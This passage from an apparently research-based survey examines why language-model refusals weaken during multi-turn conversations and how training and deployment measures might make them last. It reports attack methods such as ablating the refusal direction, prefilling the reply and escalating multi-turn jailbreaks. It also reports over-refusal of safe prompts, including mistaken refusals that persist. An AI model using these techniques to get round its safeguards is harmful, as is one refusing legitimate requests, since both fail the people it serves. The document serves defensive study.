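An assistant doesn't always have to decide whether to believe the user. If someone says their clinic has asked for a draft of a doctor's note, the assistant can write one that leaves the medical findings, dates and signature for the doctor to fill in. This gives an honest patient most of what they need and would be little help in forging a note.

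## How the growing conversation affects refusal inside the model

In open models, researchers can measure how earlier text changes the internal activity that leads to a refusal. Most of these measurements use the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose strength helps determine whether it refuses.

### The refusal direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In the model Pythia-12B, each list has 5,120 numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

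To find the refusal direction, they give the model some prompts that call for a refusal and some that don't, and record the activations at the same position near the end of each prompt. They then average each group and subtract:

**r** = average for refusal prompts − average for other prompts

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used 32 prompts per group. If one group is harmful and the other harmless, **r** also captures the difference in subject matter. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts it answered.

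The projection of an activation **x** onto **r** measures how strongly **x** points toward refusal. Researchers scale **r** to length 1, multiply each number in **x** by the matching number in **r**, and add the products. In two dimensions, for example, if **r** = (0.6, 0.8) and **x** = (2, 1), the projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs:

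adding the direction: **x**′ = **x** + α**r**

removing it: **x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **r**)**r**

In the example, adding the direction with strength α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a projection of 5. Removing it gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0.

Joad and colleagues credit Arditi and colleagues (2024) with the main finding that removing the refusal direction makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and that adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence that the direction can control refusals, but it doesn't prove that every ordinary refusal depends on it.

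### Several directions and a separate signal for harm

Later work found more than one refusal direction. Joad and colleagues computed one for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice and incomplete questions. In the model Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). They overlap considerably, since unrelated directions in so many dimensions usually have a similarity near 0. Some of the overlap arises because most of the directions were computed using the same set of harmless prompts.

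Adding any of the 11 directions made models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how they phrased the refusals. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated those refusals, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in categories such as incomplete questions.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals for safety reasons with refusals for lack of knowledge, using 213 sets of closely matched prompts. The directions for the two kinds of refusal inside the model had a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, and features specific to each reason appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse forms first and the specific reason is added afterward. If the stated reason for a refusal changes from turn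 to turn, the refusal may therefore still depend on the same internal signal.

Recognizing harm also appears to be separate from refusing. Zhao and colleagues (2025), cited in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), found a harmfulness signal at the user's instruction and a distinct refusal signal at the tokens just after it. Jailbreaks can affect either signal without affecting the other.

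Ifebi and colleagues tested this on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using harmful requests and harmless counterparts in 18 languages. In languages with less training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, the models complied much more often than in English. Yet a simple classifier could still tell the two kinds of request apart using the models' activations. Given one of each, it would score the harmful one higher at least 85% of the time.

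A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. To explain this, Ifebi and colleagues propose that the model refuses only if the projection onto the refusal direction exceeds a threshold, and that the harmfulness signal doesn't always raise it that far. However, a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, and these tests used single messages, not conversations.

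If the same thing happens under pressure, the model would write the false doctor's note while its activations still represented the request as improper, which would resemble social compliance in people.

### Refusal signals over several turns

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the projection onto the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct during conversations designed to obtain harmful answers. At the final layer, the projection was 2.35 for the direct request, 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third.

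About 94% of the fall in these figures came at the first turn, when the opening message also differed from the direct request. Only the small decline afterwards could therefore show that a growing conversation weakens the signal. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety failure doesn't require gradual erosion.

Attacks succeeded more often when the model could see the conversation history. On one set of requests, 94% succeeded with the full history, and removing it lowered the rate by about 25 points. Nearly 70% still succeeded within seven separate messages, so repeated tries without any history account for much of the success, even in a study designed to show the effect of history.

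A low projection is also an unreliable warning sign, because harmless conversations about technical subjects or fiction have low projections too. The end of the prompt may also not be the best place to measure. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copied activations from a harmful question into a model's processing of a nearly identical harmless one to see which activations would trigger a refusal. Across 40 pairs of questions, the effect was strongest just after the harmful word, in the middle layers, and weaker at the last token.

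These models process text from left to right, so later words can't change the activations of earlier ones. A user's pleading can only change what the model does afterwards with the activations from the original request.

An ordinary earlier exchange seems to affect the refusal signal much less than an attack does. Kwon and colleagues designed ALTSTEER to strengthen a refusal only when the model already leans toward one. To decide, it uses a gate that averages the cosine similarity between the last token's activation **h** and the refusal direction **r** over all *L* layers:

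*s* = (1/*L*) × Σ cos(**h***ₗ*, **r***ₗ*)

The gate activates if *s* is above zero. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it activated for 93.0% of 200 harmful prompts sent alone, and for 89.5% when they followed a harmless question on the same topic and the model's answer. The net loss was seven prompts, six of them from one of the two benchmarks. Kwon and colleagues call this a minimal test. It covers only one earlier turn, and the gate shows whether the signal is positive but not how strong it is.

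The two studies suggest that conversation length and adversarial content are different causes of weakened refusal. One harmless exchange left the refusal signal mostly intact, whereas adversarial content nearly eliminated it from the first turn. The studies used different models and measurements, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

### The model's own replies as a precedent

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, including their own earlier replies. A model that has complied earlier in a conversation can therefore become more likely to comply again, and the same is true of refusing.

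Experiments that alter the transcript support both effects. Jordan cites Anil and colleagues (2024), who raised compliance with harmful requests by putting hundreds of examples of compliance in the prompt, and Wei and colleagues (2023), who made attacks less successful by inserting examples of refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request fixed and inserted a refusal at different points earlier in the conversation. Compliance fell wherever they put it, and fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening exchange. Shuffling the earlier exchanges without changing their content also reduced compliance.

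Each new refusal adds another precedent, which may help explain why insistence rarely reversed refusals in Parikh's scenes. But a recent refusal made some models in Jordan's experiments more likely to comply. Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with exactly what they refused, so they can still comply with a narrower request.

The largest reported difference comes from *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania et al., 2025), which tested six models with the automated five-turn multilingual attacks mentioned earlier. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of conversations overall, but in only 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. Since 29% of conversations began that way, the success rate in the rest must have been about 74%. Singhania and colleagues conclude that a refusal makes later attacks harder because it remains in the context.

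However, differences between the requests could produce nearly the whole gap on their own. Suppose that a model strongly resists 30 of 100 requests. It first refuses 90% of these 30 and 2% of the other 70. It eventually complies with 5% of the first group and 75% of the second, whatever its first reply was. Overall, 54% of the attacks succeed. About 28 conversations begin with a refusal, and about 8% of those succeed. These invented figures come close to the real ones, even though the first refusal has no effect on what follows.

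The experiments that inserted refusals avoid this problem because the researchers chose where to put them. These experiments are better evidence that refusals can reinforce themselves, but they don't show that the effect is as large as the gap between 6.6% and 74%.

### Undesirable content and tipping points

Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, propose a formula to predict when a model's output will become undesirable. The two George Washington University physicists published their work on these tipping points in the journal *Patterns* in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*.

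The formula uses three average activations: **C** for the conversation so far, **B** for sample desirable phrases, and **D** for sample undesirable phrases. If **C** · (**D** − **B**) is positive, the conversation already overlaps more with the undesirable phrases, and the formula predicts that undesirable output will begin immediately.

If it is negative, the output starts out desirable but may still change, because each new phrase becomes part of the conversation. The formula predicts a change if **B** overlaps more with **D** than with itself. The number of desirable phrases before the change is then approximately

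*n*\* = [**C** · (**D** − **B**)] / [**B** · (**B** − **D**)] × exp(**B** · (**C** − **B**))

If **B** = (1, 0), **D** = (1.2, 0.5) and **C** = (1, −1), the numerator is −0.3, the denominator is −0.2 and the exponential is 1. This gives *n*\* = 1.5, so the output changes after two phrases. If earlier messages had moved **C** to (1, −0.6), closer to **D**, *n*\* would be 0.5 and the output would change after one phrase.

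Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three prompts, including a question about whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. But these models, which include GPT-2, had no refusal training. The result therefore concerns which kind of text a model drifts toward, and provides little evidence of how a trained refusal weakens.

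The order of a conversation can matter as well as its content, as *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) also argues. According to Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm in two orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other.

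They also analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. An undesirable reply was more likely if more of the earlier conversation was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7) or if the user's last message was undesirable (odds ratio 2.7). Conversation length made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.04, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.17).

These are correlations. A user who keeps returning to a harmful subject could receive undesirable replies early and late in the conversation even if the early replies didn't influence the later ones. Johnson and Huo partly address this by shuffling the messages within each conversation. Undesirable replies followed each other more often in the real order than in the shuffled versions. But the clustering was weak, and it could also arise if a harmful subject comes up for several messages in a row.

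### The first words of a reply

Many refusals begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". If refusal training mainly affects those first words, a reply that begins differently may go on to comply. Jordan cites Qi and colleagues (2024) for this idea. In tests by Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B gave no harmful answer to 97.9% of harmful prompts sent directly, and Llama 3.1 8B gave none to 96.9%. When an attacker supplied the beginning of the model's reply, those figures fell to 24.8% and 39.8%.

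This is causal evidence about a single reply. In an ordinary chat, the user can't write the start of the reply, but the transcript may influence it. Suppose again that the answer about the doctor's note depends on its first word, and that the model has a 10% chance of choosing a word that leads to the note. If a sympathetic exchange raised that chance to 20%, the user would get the note twice as often, even if the model continued from each first word just as it did before.

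That connection between turns is still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by measuring the probability at each turn that the model's first word begins a refusal, and checking whether changes in that probability predict which refusals fail.

### Do early instructions fade?

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It said ChatGPT might first recommend a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against the safeguards. In October 2025, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations.

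OpenAI's statement describes a pattern but doesn't establish its cause. Early instructions may lose influence as the conversation grows. When a model processes a token, it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, a 200-token instruction would receive 20% of the total in a 1,000-token conversation but 1% in a 20,000-token one. In practice the weights are very unequal, so an early instruction can remain influential in a long conversation.

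Many refusals also come from training rather than from an instruction in the transcript, and the model's parameters are the same on every turn. Fading would therefore mainly weaken rules that a developer writes at the start of a conversation, such as an instruction not to discuss a competitor's products.

There is little evidence so far that conversation length alone weakens refusals. Length made no clear difference in Johnson and Huo's chats, and a harmless first exchange made the models in Jordan's main experiment less likely to comply. But Jordan and Kwon et al. each tested only one earlier turn, so their results can't rule out an effect that appears after hundreds of messages.

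### How strong the evidence is

The explanations are compatible, and a learned tendency to agree with users could weaken refusals through several of them. The table ranks them by how well the evidence supports each as a cause of weaker refusals during a conversation.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies act as precedents | Inserting a refusal lowers compliance with the same final request | Causal, but mainly from attacks |
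| The refusal signal weakens | Changing the signal changes refusals, and the signal is lower during attacks | Causal for its effect on refusals, correlational for its fall during conversations |
| The first words decide the reply | Supplying the opening greatly increases harmful answers | Causal within one reply, conjectural across turns |
| Undesirable content builds up | Undesirable replies are more common after earlier undesirable content | Mostly correlational |
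| Early instructions fade | OpenAI reports weaker safeguards in long conversations | Conjectural |

None of these experiments measured the refusal signal while a user merely insisted. Researchers could do this in the tests proposed earlier, which continue copies of the same conversation in different ways, by measuring the refusal and harmfulness signals just before the model's next reply. If insistence lowered only the refusal signal, they could restore it to its earlier level and see whether the model refused again.

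## Training and deployment measures that help refusals last

Most refusal training uses single requests. A model learns to decline when someone asks for a false doctor's note, but its training may not include any conversations in which it has already declined and the user writes "please". Its response in that situation depends on habits from the rest of its training, including any habit of accommodating the user.

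### What training on single requests leaves out

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that good results on single requests do not guarantee safe replies in later turns. Two models can score identically on the same training requests even if one never gives an unsafe reply in a conversation and the other gives one in every turn.

The effect of training on a single request can still carry over to a conversation that resembles the request closely enough. Suppose training makes an unsafe continuation ten times less likely after the single request, and moving from the request to the conversation changes the probability by at most a factor of two in both the trained and original models. The continuation is then at least 10 / (2 × 2) = 2.5 times less likely in the conversation. With a factor of four, the calculation no longer guarantees any reduction. Li and colleagues did not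 measure this factor, so the strength of their guarantee in practice is unknown.

*SPINE* (2026), a test of models under sustained pressure, suggests that training coverage matters. Models held out better on unethical requests than on questions with a false assumption. One explanation is that developers train models to refuse unethical requests, such as those to endorse stereotypes, but don't train them to defend a fact against a persistent user. This is only an interpretation, because the two kinds of prompt also differ in other ways.

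Other training can also weaken refusals. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes deliberately training three models to be sycophantic. Before and after this training, the models received 296 harmful requests, each with a short appeal to something like trust or disappointment. The refusal rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in the smallest model and by 25.3 and 27.7 points in the two larger ones. Each appeal was part of a single message, so the experiment did not test sustained pressure, and some of the drop may reflect weaker refusals in general, with or without an appeal.

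### Training on what follows a refusal

A more direct approach would be to train on conversations that continue after a refusal. No published study seems to have done this with both pressure and relevant information, so this is a proposal. Developers would take a request and a refusal, then pair different follow-ups with different replies.

| Request that the model refused | User's follow-up | Reply to train |
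|---|---|---|
| A false doctor's note | "Please, I really need this" | Decline again |
| A doctor's note | The user was ill, and the clinic wants a draft to check and sign | Write a draft for the doctor to complete |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | "Seriously?" | Answer, because the refusal was a mistake |

Training on the first row alone could teach a model to repeat any refusal, whatever the user writes. The second row teaches it to respond to relevant facts, and the third to correct its own mistakes.

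A simple consistency loss covers the first and third rows. It compares the replies a model gives under pressure with those it gives to the cold request:

*L*(pressure) = *D*( P₀(reply | request) ‖ P(reply | request, refusal, pressure) )

P₀ is the model before this training and P is the model being trained. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

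*D*(P₀ ‖ P) = Σ P₀(*y*) × log( P₀(*y*) / P(*y*) )

Suppose there are only two possible replies, and the model refuses the cold request 95% of the time. The loss is about 0.09 if the model refuses 80% of the time under pressure, and zero if it still refuses 95% of the time. For the question about cleaning products, the cold reply is usually an answer, so the same loss trains the model to abandon a mistaken refusal.

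Relevant information needs a different comparison, with a new conversation that includes the information from the start:

*L*(information) = *D*( P₀(reply | request and information) ‖ P(reply | request, refusal, information) )

Developers would minimize the sum of the two losses. In practice, they could sample the old model's replies in new conversations and train the new model to give the same replies after the refusal. They would have to edit some of these replies, since a reply that ignores the user's last message would sound odd.

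This training would remove erosion but not the resampling baseline, because a perfectly consistent model still complies at each turn as often as it does with a cold request. Developers therefore need to correct bad cold replies or keep them out of the training data. They should also test the model on kinds of pressure it didn't see in training, in case it has only learned to recognize certain phrases.

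### Published consistency training

Consistency training has worked well on single messages. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added jailbreak text, such as role-play instructions, to harmful requests and trained models to reply as they had to the plain requests. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%.

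This method also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues compared the method, which matches the model's replies, with one that matches its internal activations. Averaged over two benchmarks, matching replies left an attack success rate of 5.7%, and the model answered 75.5% of harmless prompts that looked harmful. Matching activations left an attack success rate of 38.1%, but the model answered 88.3% of the harmless prompts. The training examples for jailbreaks contained only requests that the model should refuse, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that look harmful would reduce the over-refusal.

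*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing repeated pressure. A simulated user rejected a model's work on harmless tasks, such as puzzles, for up to 20 turns with neutral messages that gave no reason, and the researchers measured how frustrated the replies sounded. Training Gemma 3 27B to reply as calmly as it did without the rejections lowered its average frustration score on the puzzles from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale. Training it to match internal activations instead made the replies sound more frustrated.

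This training may have weakened refusals. Gautam and colleagues report that the success rate of harmful requests rose from 49% to 87%, perhaps because the model had learned to keep engaging calmly with anything. However, the paper is inconsistent about whether these figures measure successful attacks or refusals, and if they measure refusals, the training helped. Either way, training a model to stay calm under rejection doesn't guarantee that it will maintain a refusal, because these are different skills.

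### How TRACE trains refusals

Li and colleagues propose TRACE to protect models in conversations, but the method trains them only on single requests. Each of its 400 training examples contains a harmful request, a refusal to imitate and a reply to avoid. TRACE assigns responsibility to the tokens within a reply, not to the turns of a conversation.

For the refusal, the algorithm first estimates how much each token has to do with refusing. It uses the original model and a copy of it without the refusal direction. For token *j*, it calculates

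*r*ⱼ = log P(token | original model) − log P(token | copy without the refusal direction)

A high value means that the token is much more likely when the refusal direction is present. The algorithm then gives earlier tokens some credit for what comes after them:

*G*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + λ*G*ⱼ₊₁

The main experiments set λ to 0.5. Suppose the refusal is "I cannot help" and its three words have *r* values of 0.2, 2.0 and 0.4, in that order. Working backward from the last word, *G* is 0.4 for "help", 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.2 for "cannot" and 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.3 for "I". The word "I" contributes little to the refusal by itself but gets credit for leading to "cannot". Training gives more weight to tokens whose *G* is above the median for that reply.

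In the reply the model should avoid, the algorithm selects up to ten tokens whose probability has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. It trains against each of these tokens and against likely alternatives at the same position, so that the model doesn't just switch to a synonym. This doesn't guarantee that every alternative becomes less likely, and some of the alternatives may be harmless.

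The last part is a penalty meant to protect the model's general abilities. It uses the gradient, which describes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters. A large gradient leads to a large change in the model, so TRACE adds the size of the gradient to the loss:

total loss = *L* + *c* × ‖gradient of *L*‖

To apply the penalty with little computation, the algorithm computes the gradient **g**, moves the parameters a short distance ξ (the penalty radius) along it, and computes a second gradient **g**′ there. It then returns the parameters to their starting point and updates them with 0.1**g** + 0.9**g**′. Since *c* = 0.9ξ, a larger radius also strengthens the penalty.

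### What the penalty radius costs

Li and colleagues tested several radii on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks, the share of safe prompts refused, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Penalty radius | Attack success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.87% | 5.48% | 67.81% |
| 0.01 | 31.32% | 12.15% | 67.63% |
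| 0.05 (default) | 27.14% | 17.23% | 66.71% |
| 0.1 | 25.61% | 22.93% | 66.49% |
| 0.2 | 23.63% | 47.52% | 66.16% |

Most of the benefit comes at the smallest radius, where attack success falls by about 29 points and refusals of safe prompts rise by about 7. Raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers attack success by only 2 more points but makes the model refuse another 25% of the safe prompts. The MMLU score hardly changes, so a developer who tested only general knowledge would miss the increase in refusals of safe prompts.

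Without the penalty, attack success was even lower (20.89%), but MMLU fell to 65.42%. A small penalty restored most of the lost MMLU score, as intended, but stronger penalties unexpectedly reduced it again. The mathematical argument for the penalty covers only single small training steps, so it doesn't explain the result of a whole training run.

Li and colleagues chose their settings on Llama 3.1 8B using the same benchmarks they report, which probably inflates the results for that model. Some of the comparison figures also look wrong, because the seven attack success rates listed for the original Qwen 3.5 27B match those for the original Llama 3.1 8B to two decimal places.

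The tests used real conversations, and five of the seven attacks adapted to the model's replies. But the attacks changed and escalated their requests, and an attack counted as successful if any turn succeeded. The results therefore show that TRACE makes models harder to attack over several turns, but not whether a refusal lasts longer when a user just repeats the same request.

### Building redundant refusal mechanisms

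If a refusal depends on one internal signal, anything that weakens the signal can defeat it. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to build in spares. Their method finds a refusal direction, removes it from the model's activations, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both and trains again, for up to ten rounds. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span everything found so far, the removal is

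**h**′ = **h** − *QQ*ᵀ**h**

This removes all the directions at once, using the same operation that removes a single one. A second loss keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

The training made Llama 3 8B's refusals much more robust. Removing all ten directions from the trained model raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. In a version where each round removed only the newest direction, the success rate rose to 97%. The training may not have produced ten working mechanisms, though, because only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts.

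Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% to 11.1% for four other defenses. The difference from the best of these was not quite statistically significant. Coalson and Hong also report that the models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, more than with any of the other defenses. That figure averages ordinary requests with safe ones that look harmful. Compliance with the safe requests that look harmful fell from 92.4% in the original models to 79.6%, even though the training data included 200 such prompts.

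The main attack tests used single messages, and the main evaluation used conversations only to measure how useful the models were. Redundancy might well help against insistence if pressure weakens some refusal directions more than others, but this is untested.

### Training on reasons for refusing

A model that learns why a request is improper might use that reason to respond more flexibly than one that learns only to decline. Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods and measured how well each worked by testing the models on two collections of attacks and on 250 safe prompts that look harmful.

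| Model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals only | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Refusals with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference pairs | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Refusals only | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Refusals with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference pairs | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
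| Qwen3 8B | Refusals only | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Refusals with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preference pairs | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning to refusal training reduced over-refusal in all three models, most clearly in Gemma. It helped a great deal against one collection of attacks but little against the other. Preference training usually gave the strongest protection, but models trained this way refused about a third of the safe prompts. The reasoning also makes replies slower and more expensive. All these tests used single prompts, so they don't show how long the refusals would last.

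A model's written reasoning may also have little influence on whether it refuses. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer the model would have given anyway. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning seldom explored a harmful interpretation. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. But a model needn't explore much to recognize a clearly harmful prompt, so the limited exploration is weaker evidence for their claim than it seems.

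Their remedy is to reward the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns more for exploring harmful possibilities, up to a cap, while the answer earns more for being safe:

reward for reasoning = min(harm score of the reasoning, 0.3)

reward for answer = 1 − harm score of the answer

The aim is a model that can consider the worst interpretation of a request without acting on it. Kim and Kumar report that their model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among open models of its size. But the reasoning may contain harmful material, so developers would have to keep it from users.

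### Do reasoned refusals last longer?

The Italian schoolchildren who gave a reason when they rejected leading questions were less inclined to social compliance than those who simply said "no". Giving reasons might help a model in a similar way. If the model explains that it is refusing because the note would be false, that reason stays in the transcript, and pleading doesn't refute it. A bare "I can't help with that" gives the model less to be consistent with.

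But an explanation can also help the user get around the refusal by showing which pretext to try next, and it may give away part of what the user wanted. Kwon and colleagues adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B so that it explained its refusals and offered alternatives. The share of replies with a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. Among replies that offered any alternative, the share with an unsafe one rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because alternatives had also become more common, replies with unsafe ones rose from about 2% of all replies to about 13%.

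An experiment could settle whether reasons make refusals last. Researchers would take a large set of improper requests and insert one of three refusals into each transcript:

- a bare refusal
- a refusal that gives the relevant reason
- a refusal of the same length that adds only polite filler.

The researchers would then apply the same content-free pressure to all three versions for several turns and compare the hazards. Inserting the refusals keeps differences between requests from distorting the comparison. The filler version tests whether any benefit comes only from the refusal's greater length.

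A fourth set of conversations should supply a fact that makes the request acceptable, to check that the model still changes its reply when it should. Researchers would need roughly 430 independent conversations per version to detect a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of refusals that fail. They could find out whether training on reasons has a lasting effect by training two copies of a model on the same requests, one with bare refusals and one with refusals that give reasons, and repeating the test.

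### Periodic reminders

Companies can also intervene during a conversation, for example by reminding the model of its instructions every few turns. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, a small study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Nine simulated users each had three 12-turn conversations, one with periodic reminders to stay grounded in evidence, one with a single safety instruction and one with neither.

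Automated judges scored how far the model endorsed the user's unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Reminders lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. Reminders and the single instruction differed by 0.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.18). The reminders seem to have helped, but there is no sign that repeating the instruction helped more than giving it once. Twelve turns may be too few for the effect of a single instruction to fade, and the study did not measure refusals.

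Reminders probably have small drawbacks for ordinary users. A 100-token reminder every five turns adds 1,000 tokens to a 50-turn conversation, and the model has to process each reminder again at every later turn. Frequent safety reminders could also make a model needlessly wary in harmless conversations, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### Limits on conversation length

In February 2023 Microsoft limited its new Bing chatbot to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, after long conversations produced strange and hostile replies. The company began to relax the limits within days because users wanted longer conversations.

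A limit on conversation length helps only if the model becomes more likely to give way as the conversation goes on. Suppose its chance of giving way is 2% at the first turn and rises by two percentage points each turn, reaching 20% at the tenth. A user who insists for ten turns succeeds 69% of the time. With a limit of five turns, the user has to start a new conversation halfway through, which resets the chance to 2%, and succeeds 46% of the time. If the chance stayed at 2% at every turn, the user would succeed 18% of the time with or without the limit.

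In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analyzed more than a million words of conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged one man's delusions for nearly a month. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This is a single case and doesn't concern refusals, but it suggests that a company could intervene when safety tools flag messages instead of after a fixed number of turns.

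A fixed limit on conversation length is hard on people with legitimate long tasks, such as editing a book or fixing a large program, because they lose the context they have built up and have to explain everything again. A company could instead restart a conversation from a summary when an early-warning monitor raises an alert. The summary would have to keep the relevant facts and leave out the pleading, and an error in it could mislead the model for the rest of the task.

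### Letting a model end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in its chat app in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters. The user can immediately start a new conversation, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Ending a conversation stops the pressure from building up, but like a length limit, it doesn't stop the user from trying again in a new one. A model may also end ordinary conversations by mistake. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 conversations are abusive, and that a model ends 90 of these along with 0.1% of the others. It then ends about 100 ordinary conversations and 90 abusive ones. Someone in distress may be angry and repetitive, and losing the conversation could do them real harm. Anthropic told its models not to end conversations when a user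 might be at risk of hurting themselves or others.

### When mistaken refusals last too

Any method that makes refusals last can also make mistaken refusals last. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 12 of 100 safe requests but corrects half of these mistakes when the user objects, leaving six people without the help they should get. If training then makes the model correct only two of the 12, ten people go without help, even though the model's first replies are no worse. The usual tests of over-refusal use one message per prompt and would miss this change. Testers should add a follow-up to each mistaken refusal and count how many remain.

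The refusal rates in these tests don't apply to everyday use, because researchers choose safe prompts that look harmful. If 2% of everyday requests were of this kind, TRACE would wrongly refuse about one request in 410 at its smallest radius and one in 105 at its largest. But these refusals would mostly affect people who regularly ask such questions, such as nurses, novelists and security researchers. At the largest radius, TRACE could refuse nearly half of their legitimate questions.
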